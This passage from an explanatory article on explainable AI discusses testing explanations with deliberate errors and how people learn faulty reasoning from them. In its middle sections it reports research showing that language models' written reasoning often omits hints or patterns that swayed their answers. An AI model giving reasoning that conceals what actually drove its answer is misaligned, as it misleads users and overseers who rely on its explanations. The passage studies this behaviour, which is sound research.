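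A stronger test would include some texts with a deliberate error, such as a statement that a patient's age lowered the predicted risk when the chart shows that it raised it. If people rated these texts as highly as the correct ones, their ratings would be weak evidence of accuracy. Such errors can do lasting harm. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people learned faulty reasoning from incorrect explanations, even when the AI's advice was correct, and kept using that reasoning after they stopped working with the AI.

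### Do language models state their real reasons?

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can look like the logical trace of a rule-based program, in which the listed rules produce the conclusion, but the model's answer may depend on something that is not in the text.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by changing the prompt. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

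In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write longer reasoning. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

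Current models may behave very differently. The hints were also artificial. A model may be more likely to write down what influenced it when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps. Still, the results show that written reasoning can be detailed and sensible while leaving out a decisive influence on the answer.

This is a good argument for letting a solver make the decision and using the language model only to put it into words. Readers can then check the text against the solver's trace. If the language model also makes the decision, a plausible explanation is much harder to verify.

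### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments gave one group a symbolic system and another a neural network for the same task. The bottle experiment showed people two parts of one robot, and *Rules or Weights?* explained each network with two surrogates. They can help designers choose an explanation, but they cannot show whether people understand or trust rule-based systems more than neural ones.

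A direct test would need a rule-based program and a neural network that give the same answers, including the same mistakes. Otherwise people might prefer the more accurate system. One group could see a shortened trace of the program. Others could see the features that most influenced the network's answers, or a decision tree that approximates the network. Each system would also need a group without explanations.

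Participants should predict the system's answers in ordinary and unusual cases, and decide whether to follow advice that is sometimes wrong. They should do this over several sessions, in case the effect of the explanations fades. Researchers could also ask them to find a mistake in the system. A trace can lead them to the rule that caused a wrong answer. This may be a greater advantage than being easier to understand at first, but these experiments did not measure it.
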